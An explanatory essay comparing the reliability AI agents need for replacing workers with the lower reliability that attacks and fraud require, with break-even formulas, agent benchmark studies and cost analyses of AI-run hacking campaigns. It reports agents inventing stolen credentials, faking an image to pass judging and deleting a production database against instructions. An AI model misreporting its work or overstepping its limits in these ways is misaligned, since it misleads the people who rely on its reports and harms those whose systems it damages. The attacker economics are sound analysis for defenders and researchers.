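# Why disruption needs less reliability than productive automation

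## The claim and the two ways of counting success

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents fail often, and may fail at a task they completed the day before. How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. In October 2026, a security researcher watched one hacker's agents try more than 1,200 websites and break into those of more than 100 companies, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. The agents failed on more than nine sites in ten. An employer would dismiss a clerk who failed that often, but the successful break-ins gave the hacker good reason to continue.

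The claim is that many kinds of disruption have a far lower break-even success rate than replacing a worker does. The break-even success rate is the lowest success rate at which using the system is worthwhile. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, an attempt is worthwhile on average when p times the gain from a success exceeds the cost of the attempt plus (1 − p) times the loss from a failure. One explanation for the difference is who bears the loss from a failure. An employer bears it in full, since somebody has to find the faulty invoice, correct it and placate the customer. A thief whose agent fails to break into a website usually has nothing to repair and can move on to another.

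Productive automation means AI doing paid work well enough that an employer can stop paying a person to do it. This bar is deliberately high. A program that drafts letters for a clerk to correct does not count, even though it may well be worth its price, because the employer still pays the clerk. Disruption means sabotage, theft, fraud, extortion or destabilization, whether a person orders it or an AI system starts it on its own. Reliability means how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task, as distinct from whether it can succeed at all.

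The deployment gap is the difference between how well AI systems perform in tests and how much real work they have taken over. If the claim is right, a wide gap is at most evidence that agents are not reliable enough for productive automation. They may have passed the lower threshold for disruption some time ago. This matters in practice because someone who sees agents pass difficult tests but replace few workers may conclude that the tests overstate their abilities, and that agents too unreliable for office work are also too unreliable to do serious harm. The claim undermines only the second conclusion.

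The claim is that disruption needs less reliability than productive automation, not that attacks are easy. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, grants that attackers can repeat their campaigns until one works, but adds that each campaign must still get past the full set of defences, and that a failure which alerts the defender may expose the attackers' techniques or infrastructure and make the next campaign harder. The claim also covers "many" cases rather than all, because some harms may require repeated success. In Lohn's example, an intruder who wants to remain inside a network may have to succeed many times because the defenders keep finding and expelling them.

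The claim does not imply that an AI system could seize power. That would presumably take a long run of successes against opponents who notice and respond, so it is much more like the employer's problem than the thief's. Even a low break-even rate only determines which attempts are worth making, not how much damage they do in total or who gains overall when both sides have the same tools. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and found the field too varied for a single answer about which side AI will favour.

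### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent makes k attempts, each with the same success rate p, and suppose the attempts are independent, i.e. the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Whatever remains is the chance of one or more successes:

at-least-once rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is simpler:

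every-time rate = p^k

Research papers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. They look almost alike on the page and describe very different things. For ten attempts the formulas give:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 57% | about 0% | 57 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8 |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 35% | 65 |
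| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 90% | 10 |

The top row is roughly the hacker's success rate per website. At that rate, ten attempts are more likely than not to produce at least one break-in, but the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a hundred billion. An agent that succeeds half the time is almost certain to have at least one success and one failure in ten attempts. Even at a 90% success rate, an agent completes ten tasks without an error only about a third of the time.

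The distance between the two rates is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k. The expression stays the same if p and 1 − p change places, so it is symmetrical around one half, and for any k above 1 it reaches its maximum there. With ten attempts the maximum is 99.8 percentage points. As p approaches 1 the distance closes, and near the end it is roughly k times the remaining failure rate: ten attempts with a 1% failure rate leave about ten points. (It also closes as p approaches 0, for the dull reason that an agent which never succeeds does badly on both counts.)

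We can also solve the same formulas for p. An agent needs a p of about 21% to have a 90% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about 99% to have the same chance of succeeding in all ten. Most of the argument that disruption needs less reliability than productive work rests on this difference.

The two rates also rise at different stages of an agent's improvement. If p rises from 1% to 20%, the at-least-once rate over ten attempts rises from about 10% to 89%, while the every-time rate stays practically zero. If p then rises from 50% to 99%, the at-least-once rate hardly changes because it was already near 100%, but the every-time rate rises from 0.1% to 90%. Early progress therefore mainly helps users who need one success, while later progress mainly helps those who need consistency. If agents improve gradually, we should expect a period in which they are already useful to the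 first group but still disappointing to the second.

The every-time rate overstates the reliability an employer needs. Human workers also make mistakes, and a firm can tolerate some errors if it can catch them cheaply. The at-least-once rate may overstate the attacker's prospects, because a single success may not cover the cost of the campaign. The two formulas mark the ends of a scale, and actual jobs and crimes fall at various points along it.

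### What happens when attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that runs are independent, which is not true of real agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied repeated runs on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. Over ten runs, an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. In a three-run trial, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. With that success rate and k = 10, the formulas predict that it would solve nearly 100% of tasks at least once and 0.4% every time. The predicted gap between the two rates is more than 99 points, but the measured gap is about 42.

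The reason is that p is an average over tasks with different success rates. By subtraction, the agent failed about 22% of the tasks in all ten runs, solved 36% in all ten, and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. Repeated attempts help only on tasks where the outcome varies. If an agent always solved half of its tasks and never solved the other half, its average success rate, at-least-once rate and every-time rate would all be 50%, however many times it tried.

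The three-run results show the same pattern. If runs were independent, the GPT-5 agent would be expected to solve 19% of tasks in all three runs, but it solved 45.4%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures are 35% and 61.2%. Newer models will probably score higher on all of these measures, so these figures will become outdated, but the mixture of easy and hopeless tasks is likely to last longer.

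This corrects the table in both directions. An attacker who repeatedly sends the same agent against the same website will gain less than the formula predicts, because some sites are too hard for it. He can partly avoid the problem by switching targets. An employer is better off than p^k implies if he can tell beforehand which tasks belong to the 36%, because he can then hand over those and keep the rest. This is a demanding condition, since sorting the tasks takes knowledge and time, but it means that automating selected tasks can be useful even when the average success rate is unimpressive.

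An agent's p also depends on the instructions and the environment. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to spell out what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from the wording of the instructions. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness with which a model picks its words made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so. Vague instructions and changing screens are common in offices, so a success rate measured in a tidy test may not hold there.

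### Lucky once, lucky always

The contrast between needing one success and needing unbroken success is much older than AI agents. On 12 October 1984, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and most of her cabinet were staying for a party conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) reported the next day that the IRA had claimed responsibility in a statement to the Press Association in Dublin.

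The statement's best-known sentence appears in slightly different wordings. *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* (Mac Eoin, 2001), an anniversary article in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*, gives it as "we only have to be lucky once", followed by "you will have to be lucky always". The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* has the same words with different punctuation. Other versions read "we have only to be lucky once". The differences don't affect the meaning, because in every version the IRA judges itself by the at-least-once rate and the government by the every-time rate.

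The IRA's claim that it needed to be lucky only once somewhat overstated its own position. The bomber hid the device in the hotel 24 days before it went off, and the police later identified him and he went to prison. The argument is strongest when attempts take little time and effort and whoever makes them survives the failures, conditions that software meets better than the bombing did.

Computer security has a similar saying, which may or may not come from Brighton: defenders must be right all the time, attackers only once. Practitioners have heard it so often that they are tired of it. *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, concedes that attackers have a significant edge but argues that defenders should stop relying on keeping them out and assume that someone is already inside. On that view, the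 contest starts with the first break-in, so one success may not be enough for the attacker. Security Boulevard's *Time to Retire a Cybersecurity Cliché* (2021) calls the saying the "defender's dilemma" and rejects both halves, partly because the saying suggests that attackers need not work hard and that an organization will fail whatever it does.

The arithmetic behind the saying is sound. A defender who stops 92% of attempts has only a 43% chance of stopping ten in a row, if the attempts are independent. But the saying leaves out cost. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor prefers to treat security as economics and ask what resources the attackers have and how much they value their target. That is close to asking what success rate an attacker needs to break even, and it is the more useful question because an attack can be possible but not worthwhile.

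The old saying compares attackers with defenders, whereas the claim about AI compares attackers with employers. The two comparisons overlap in network defence, which is also paid work. Lohn notes that defenders have to keep systems running while they protect them, and cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update that grounded airlines in 2024. He thinks poor reliability probably hurts attackers less. An AI agent that takes over a defender's work must therefore meet the standard of productive automation, while an attacking agent need not.

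## Why replacing a worker takes consistent quality

An employer who gives a job to an agent gains from the correct outputs, loses from the wrong ones and pays to run the agent either way. Call the value of a correct output V, the loss from an error L, and the cost of running the agent and checking its work c. One output then brings in pV − (1 − p)L − c on average. This is above zero only if

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

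and the right-hand side is the employer's break-even success rate.

A hypothetical firm uses an agent to process invoices. A correct invoice is worth $4 to the firm, an error costs it $100 in refunds, phone calls and lost goodwill, and c is close to zero. To make money, the firm needs the agent to get more than 100/104 of the invoices right, or about 96%. An accuracy of 90% would be a good result on most tests, but the firm would lose an average of $6.40 per invoice.

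The threshold depends mostly on L, the cost of an error. It is 50% if an error costs $4, 83% if it costs $20, and 99.6% if it costs $1,000. Cheaper computing barely lowers the threshold because c is already near zero, but making errors cheaper to undo lowers it a great deal.

L is also an average, so rare but very expensive errors can make up most of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If one in 500 of the invoice agent's errors cost $25,000, that alone would add $50 to L, and a short trial would probably not include such an error.

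An employer who already has a competent clerk needs a more reliable agent than one who would otherwise leave the work undone. If the clerk costs $2 per invoice and gets 99% right, the firm earns 96 cents on each. The agent needs a success rate of about 97% to match that, and the firm gains from replacing the clerk only if the agent does better. A more careless clerk would be easier to replace, because the success rate the agent needs depends on how well the current worker does the job.

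### What checking costs

A firm can have a person check all of the agent's work and correct the errors. Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of invoices right, and checking an invoice takes a fraction f of the time needed to do one by hand. If the checker catches every error and redoes the faulty invoices herself, she spends on average f + (1 − p) of the original time per invoice, so the firm saves labour only if f is smaller than p. If the agent gets 90% right and checking takes 60% of the time, the firm saves 30% of the labour but still pays a person for the other 70%. With the same agent, the firm saves no labour if checking takes 90% of the time.

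Checking is slow when it means redoing the work, as when someone has to look at the receipts to verify an expense report. Checkers also miss errors, particularly when most of what they read is correct. If the agent gets 90% of invoices right and the checker catches 90% of the errors, 1% of invoices still go out wrong. Those errors cost an average of $1 for every invoice processed, a quarter of what a correct invoice is worth. Checking only a sample takes less work but lets most errors through.

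*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same threshold with an economic model in which a worker who gets a bad result prompts the AI again and checks again until the result is right. If each round takes time t and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. This is less than the manual time only if q is greater than f, the ratio of t to the manual time.

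Their model also shows that an employer can tolerate a poor success rate when bad results are quick to spot and throw away, which puts the employer in much the same position as the thief. In one numerical example, the AI carries out three consecutive steps and the worker checks only the final result. A run succeeds about 26% of the time, but each check takes 4 units of time, so the expected time is 15.6 units. Giving each step to whichever of the two is expected to be faster on that step alone would take 35.4 units.

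However, the example makes assumptions that favor the AI. The worker catches every fault, failed runs do no damage, and checking all three steps takes no longer than checking the last one. It also assumes that repeated runs are independent, which real agents' runs are not. Software with good automatic tests comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but an agent that pays refunds to customers is far from meeting them, because the money has gone by the time someone checks.

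### One bad step spoils the product

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used the name for production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the whole product. His model multiplies the quality of the tasks instead of adding it up. If each of n steps preserves a share q of the product's value on average, the finished product keeps q^n of it. The every-time rate has the same formula, with attempts in place of steps. For 20 steps, a q of 99% leaves 82% of the value, 95% leaves 36%, and 90% leaves 12%.

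Small differences in care therefore produce large differences in output, and Kremer used this to explain why wages rise so steeply with skill and why careful workers end up working together. For the same reason, firms with the most careful staff have the most to lose from an unreliable agent. Suppose a firm replaces one of its 20 workers with an agent that has a q of 90%. If all 20 workers had a q of 99%, the firm loses about 7% of the product's full value. If they all had a q of 90%, it loses nothing, and hiring a 99% worker instead would have added only about 1% of that value.

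How much of the economy works like this is an open question. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that applies Kremer's theory to AI, argues that most real production does, and gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In jobs at the other extreme, such as labeling photographs in an archive, an agent's mistake on one label doesn't make the others worse, so the value of the work falls only in proportion to the errors.

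Where the theory does apply, automation should come in jumps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Firms may then have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise in the meantime, because the tasks they still do are the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the automation risk of single tasks, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

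Demirer and colleagues also find thresholds in their model. A longer run of unsupervised steps needs fewer checks but is less likely to succeed as a whole. Better AI may therefore change little until it makes a longer run worthwhile, and then the firm reorganizes the work all at once. If this is right, slow automation today is weak evidence that automation will stay slow.

### Long tasks and an agent's half-life

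Agents are also more likely to fail at longer tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results: an agent has the same chance of making a mistake that makes the task fail in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

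Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. At the time, 50% horizons were doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Faster doubling shortens the wait in proportion.

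The constant-failure-rate model fit fairly well for the best agent in Ord's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long. It fit badly for the later Claude Opus 4.5. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a tenth as long. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes.

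Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a parameter k describes how the failure rate changes. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. An employer who needs high reliability has to stay with short tasks, so this is bad news. Starting from Opus 4.5's measured 50% horizon, the two curves give:

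| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 13 min | |
| 99% | 4 min | 15 seconds | |

Even the Weibull curve gives a longer 80% horizon than METR's figure. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a much lower k than other agents and is puzzled that it did not, though the data for any single model are noisy. The bottom row is the least certain, because the kind of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons, which much useful work requires, "deeply uncertain".

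The failure rate may not fall within tasks at all. If it is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the tasks on which an agent gets far are mostly the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though the rate within each task stays the same. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of curve METR uses is compatible with a constant rate within each task whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Opus 4.5 easily meets that condition, since its 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but it is little evidence about whether the rate changes within a task.

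Repeated runs can help, because if tasks differ in difficulty, runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao applied this to METR's data. For five leading models in the older release, Zhao found evidence that the failure rate rises at some point during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones, instead of staying constant or falling. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had estimated how long the tasks take humans. The method also needs assumptions that Zhao concedes the data cannot verify, and the same pattern would appear if long tasks were harder per minute than short ones.

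The curves all show that a 50% horizon is a very poor guide to what an agent can do unattended, which matters more to an employer than the dispute does. Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average if an agent must succeed in four runs out of four. Under Ord's original model it would shrink by a factor of four, so agents repeat their successes better than that model implies, but their horizon still falls by more than half.

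### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

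Two years of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although average success rose a good deal. Models that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

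To score consistency on each task, the team doubled the success rate over the five runs, subtracted one and squared the result. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, while a task that it always or never solves scores 1. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The team deliberately made the measure independent of ability, but an employer needs both consistency and ability. The tests also cover only two kinds of work, with one software set-up for each.

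An employer could tolerate a mediocre success rate if the agent knew when it had failed, because a person would have to check only the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. On average, recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help a person find the failures. The agents' ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

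Severe violations of the rules were rare on τ-bench, and the latest models broke them less often. The most common failure was getting a charge or a refund wrong, the sort of error that makes L large. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

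Supervision can make agents more consistent. In a further experiment on their desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times. A simulated user who knew the marking criteria told the agents what they had got wrong. The share of tasks completed in all three trials rose from 45% to 63% for the GPT-5 agent and from 36% to 63% for Kimi, a Chinese model. When the agents learned only that they had failed, the shares were 56% for GPT-5 and 50% for Kimi. Specific feedback therefore helped more than retrying alone, but in an office somebody has to give that feedback, and their time is part of c.

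### How much work agents have taken over

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring whether an employer could replace a worker. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

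When the index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best rate had risen more than sixfold in less than a year, but the best agent still failed on about five projects in six.

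The projects are worth a little under $600 each on average, and the Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. If the agent spent the whole budget, the break-even formula gives a required success rate of about 26%, assuming that checking is free and errors are harmless. The agent presumably spent less on many projects, which would lower the threshold. But checking costs a good deal and errors harm a client with a deadline, and both raise the threshold.

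The Center learned how difficult the checking is when it tried to automate it. It built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its acceptance rate matched the human one. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times as many as the human judges did. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a handsome picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself would have noticed. Judging such work takes the same skills as doing it, so an employer cannot assume that a second agent will check the first one cheaply. (A critic can still be useful. The Center found that results improved when one agent reviewed another's draft and sent it back for revision.)

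A low automation rate does not necessarily show that agents are inconsistent, since a project may be beyond their abilities. Often, though, a single flaw is enough to make a project fail, which is Kremer's theory applied within one product. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Sehwag, a researcher on the index, gives the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

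The index does not support Ord's model, however. The agents' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. The agents failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that take people a long time. The half-life described software and research tasks, and Ord had warned that it might not apply to others.

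Even a high score on the index would not show that AI can replace a worker. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to indicate full automation. Freelancers receive a brief with the files attached, while employees often have to work out what the task should be.

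Clients don't always insist on professional quality. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports a US survey from September in which 57.5% of people who needed digital or creative work used AI to do it themselves, while 19.1% paid or hired someone. Some of those who used AI would never have hired anyone, but others probably accepted worse work because it was cheap. Freelancers lose that work without any agent having to match them. Repair work is also common. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports that, in the same survey, clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish something AI had made, though this figure is rough because only 144 digital freelancers took part.

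OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's prediction that the tasks left to humans become more valuable. But it may only mean that clients with bigger projects are more likely to mention AI, and both companies have an interest in the more favorable interpretation.

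### Causes other than reliability

Liability is another reason for firms to keep people in their jobs, and it hardly constrains a criminal. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. A firm that deploys an agent may be liable for the agent's mistakes without having an employee to discipline or a supplier willing to pay. Liability raises L, so its effect depends partly on how reliable the agent is, but a legal department may block even an agent that comfortably passes the break-even test.

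Integrating even a good agent takes time. The agent needs access to records and permissions in systems that firms built for people, and the steps of the work may be in an awkward order. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two of which AI does fairly well. If those two are adjacent, one check covers both, and total cost falls from 28 units to about 24. If other steps separate them, each AI result needs its own check, and using no AI costs least. In the data, among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI carried out fewer of those steps when they were scattered. A firm can rearrange its work, but that requires new job descriptions and will probably cause disputes.

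Employees know many things that are not in any file the agent can read, such as which customer always pays late or what the manager meant by "the usual format". Without this context, a capable agent can look unreliable. Regulation is a separate obstacle where the law requires a qualified person to make a decision or sign a document, as with audits and prescriptions. Habit is another, because managers keep routines that work and some customers want to talk to a person.

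The deployment gap is therefore hard to interpret. A firm may keep its clerks because its agent fails too often or because its lawyers have not yet approved an agent that works well, and the employment figures look the same in both cases.

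## How repeated attempts make a low success rate pay

An attacker can calculate a break-even success rate in the same way as an employer. Let c be the cost of one attempt, G the gain from a success and F the loss from a failure. One attempt then brings in pG − (1 − p)F − c on average, which is above zero only if

p > (c + F) / (G + F)

When a thief's agent fails to get into a website, F is usually close to zero, so the condition becomes p > c/G. If an attempt costs $4 and access to a site is worth $500, the thief needs a success rate above 0.8%.

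An attacker with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs c and failures do him no other harm, each success costs him c/p on average. At an 8% success rate and $4 an attempt, that is 12.5 attempts, or $50 including the failures, so he makes money on average whenever access is worth more than $50.

The result depends heavily on F. For an attempt that costs $4, the break-even rates are:

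| Loss per failure (F) | Access worth $50 | Access worth $500 | Access worth $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $5 | 16% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| $50 | 54% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| $500 | 92% | 50% | 9.2% |

If each failure costs a thief $500 and each success earns him $50, he needs to succeed 92% of the time, which makes him hardly better off than the firm with the invoices. Conversely, some honest work has harmless failures. Many software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, and a bounty hunter who submits only genuine flaws can discard his agent's failures as freely as a thief can.

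The formula assumes that the attacker can tell at no cost whether an attempt has worked. It also treats success as a single event, although a theft may take several steps, such as getting into a site, reaching the payment system and moving the money. The every-time rate applies here because every step must work, so p is the product of the steps' success rates. If there are three independent steps and each works one time in five, the whole theft works 0.8% of the time, which is the break-even rate for a $4 attempt at a $500 prize. An agent that fails at 80% of its steps can therefore still break even, provided that failing late costs no more than failing early.

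### The Cairn campaign

The hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites in the autumn of 2026 used Cairn, an open-source platform that divides a problem among several AI agents and lets them share results. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the cybersecurity company NorForge, found about two dozen copies that criminals were using and had left visible on the internet. He could watch the agents at work, including their failures. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, published on 19 October, describes the most prolific of these criminals, a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker instructed the agents in fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

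Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. It targeted 1,200 sites and broke into 100, a success rate of about 8%, so each attempt cost about $4 and each break-in about $50. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports two more of NorForge's estimates: an average of $5 per task, including failed and abandoned ones, and an average success rate of about 10% across the groups that Fagerland studied. These also imply $50 per success. The agreement adds only a little support, because the same researcher made all the estimates from overlapping data, and the groups were attempting different things.

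As TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out, the token cost is an estimate. It also leaves out servers, accounts and the hacker's own time. If these cost another $5,000, each attempt costs about $8. The break-even rate for access worth $500 then rises from 0.8% to 1.7%, which is still only a fifth of the rate the agents achieved. Costs that do not depend on the number of sites also add less to the cost of each attempt as the campaign grows.

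A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, according to Reuters. At that rate, 100 break-ins would have taken 96 days if done one after another, but the whole campaign lasted about three weeks, so several must have run at once. If a person earning $20 an hour had spent 23 hours on each site, each attempt would have cost $460, and the break-even success rate for access worth $500 would have been 92%. A human hacker would give up on most sites much sooner because his time is expensive, but it is worth continuing past that point when attempts are cheap.

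The $500 is an assumption and may be too high. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had fixed the problem and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other companies on the hacker's list did not reply. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, if any, and iXBT notes that the news site The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions.

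The hacker apparently wanted lasting access to the shops' payment systems in order to steal money later, so most of the break-ins may never have brought in any. If one in ten did, about 0.8% of attempts would have led to a theft, at a cost of about $500 in tokens per theft. That would make the attacks much less profitable than the $50 cost per break-in suggests, but they would still pay if each theft brought in a few thousand dollars.

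Some thefts bring in more than a support site does. Reuters mentions a different spree, which the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented in September. AI agents helped breach 25 companies, and thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. Reuters does not report how many companies the agents failed to breach, so we can't calculate a success rate. Investigators who start from the victims will usually lack that number.

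### Checking what the agent claims

A thief can often recognize success immediately, because the login works or the money arrives. If a program can check this, sorting successes from failures takes almost no effort. Sorting takes more work when an agent reports successes it has not had, as happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

The hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002, attributes it to the Chinese state and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to six, the success rate was between 10% and 20%. That is somewhat higher than in the Cairn campaign, even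 though these organizations were better defended. However, people directed the work in this campaign.

By Anthropic's estimate, the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to validate everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

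We can estimate the size of this obstacle by adding checking to the formula. Suppose the agent reports a share r of its failures as successes, and each report costs v to check. The cost per attempt rises from c to

c + v(p + (1 − p)r)

In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken Claude one to four hours. If a hacker's time is worth $120 an hour, spending ten minutes to check a reported success costs $20. Suppose an attempt costs $4 and a success earns $500. If the agent falsely reports success in a fifth of its failures, and failures are otherwise harmless to the hacker, the break-even success rate rises from 0.8% to about 1.7%. Even if the agent reported success every time, the break-even rate would be only 4.8%.

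False claims therefore cost the attacker some money and make the attack a good deal less autonomous, but he needs to check only the attempts that the agent reports as successful, whereas an employer has to look for errors in everything the agent delivers. If a hacker believes a false claim about a password, he wastes a login attempt. False claims are a bigger problem in espionage, where the product is information. A spy who passes on an invented document may mislead the people who rely on it, and an expert may need much longer than ten minutes to recognize that it was invented.

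There are also reasons to doubt parts of Anthropic's account. The company names no victims, gives no exact number of intrusions and publishes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that outsiders could use to check its findings. It could observe only the hackers' use of Claude. It estimated how much work the agents did from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. These are a poor guide to how much depended on the hackers, because an operator who picks the right target and approves the right attack sends very few requests. Anthropic also sells the model and recommends it to defenders, so it has an interest in the model appearing capable. The passage about invented credentials is easier to believe because it makes the model look worse.

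### What a failure gives away

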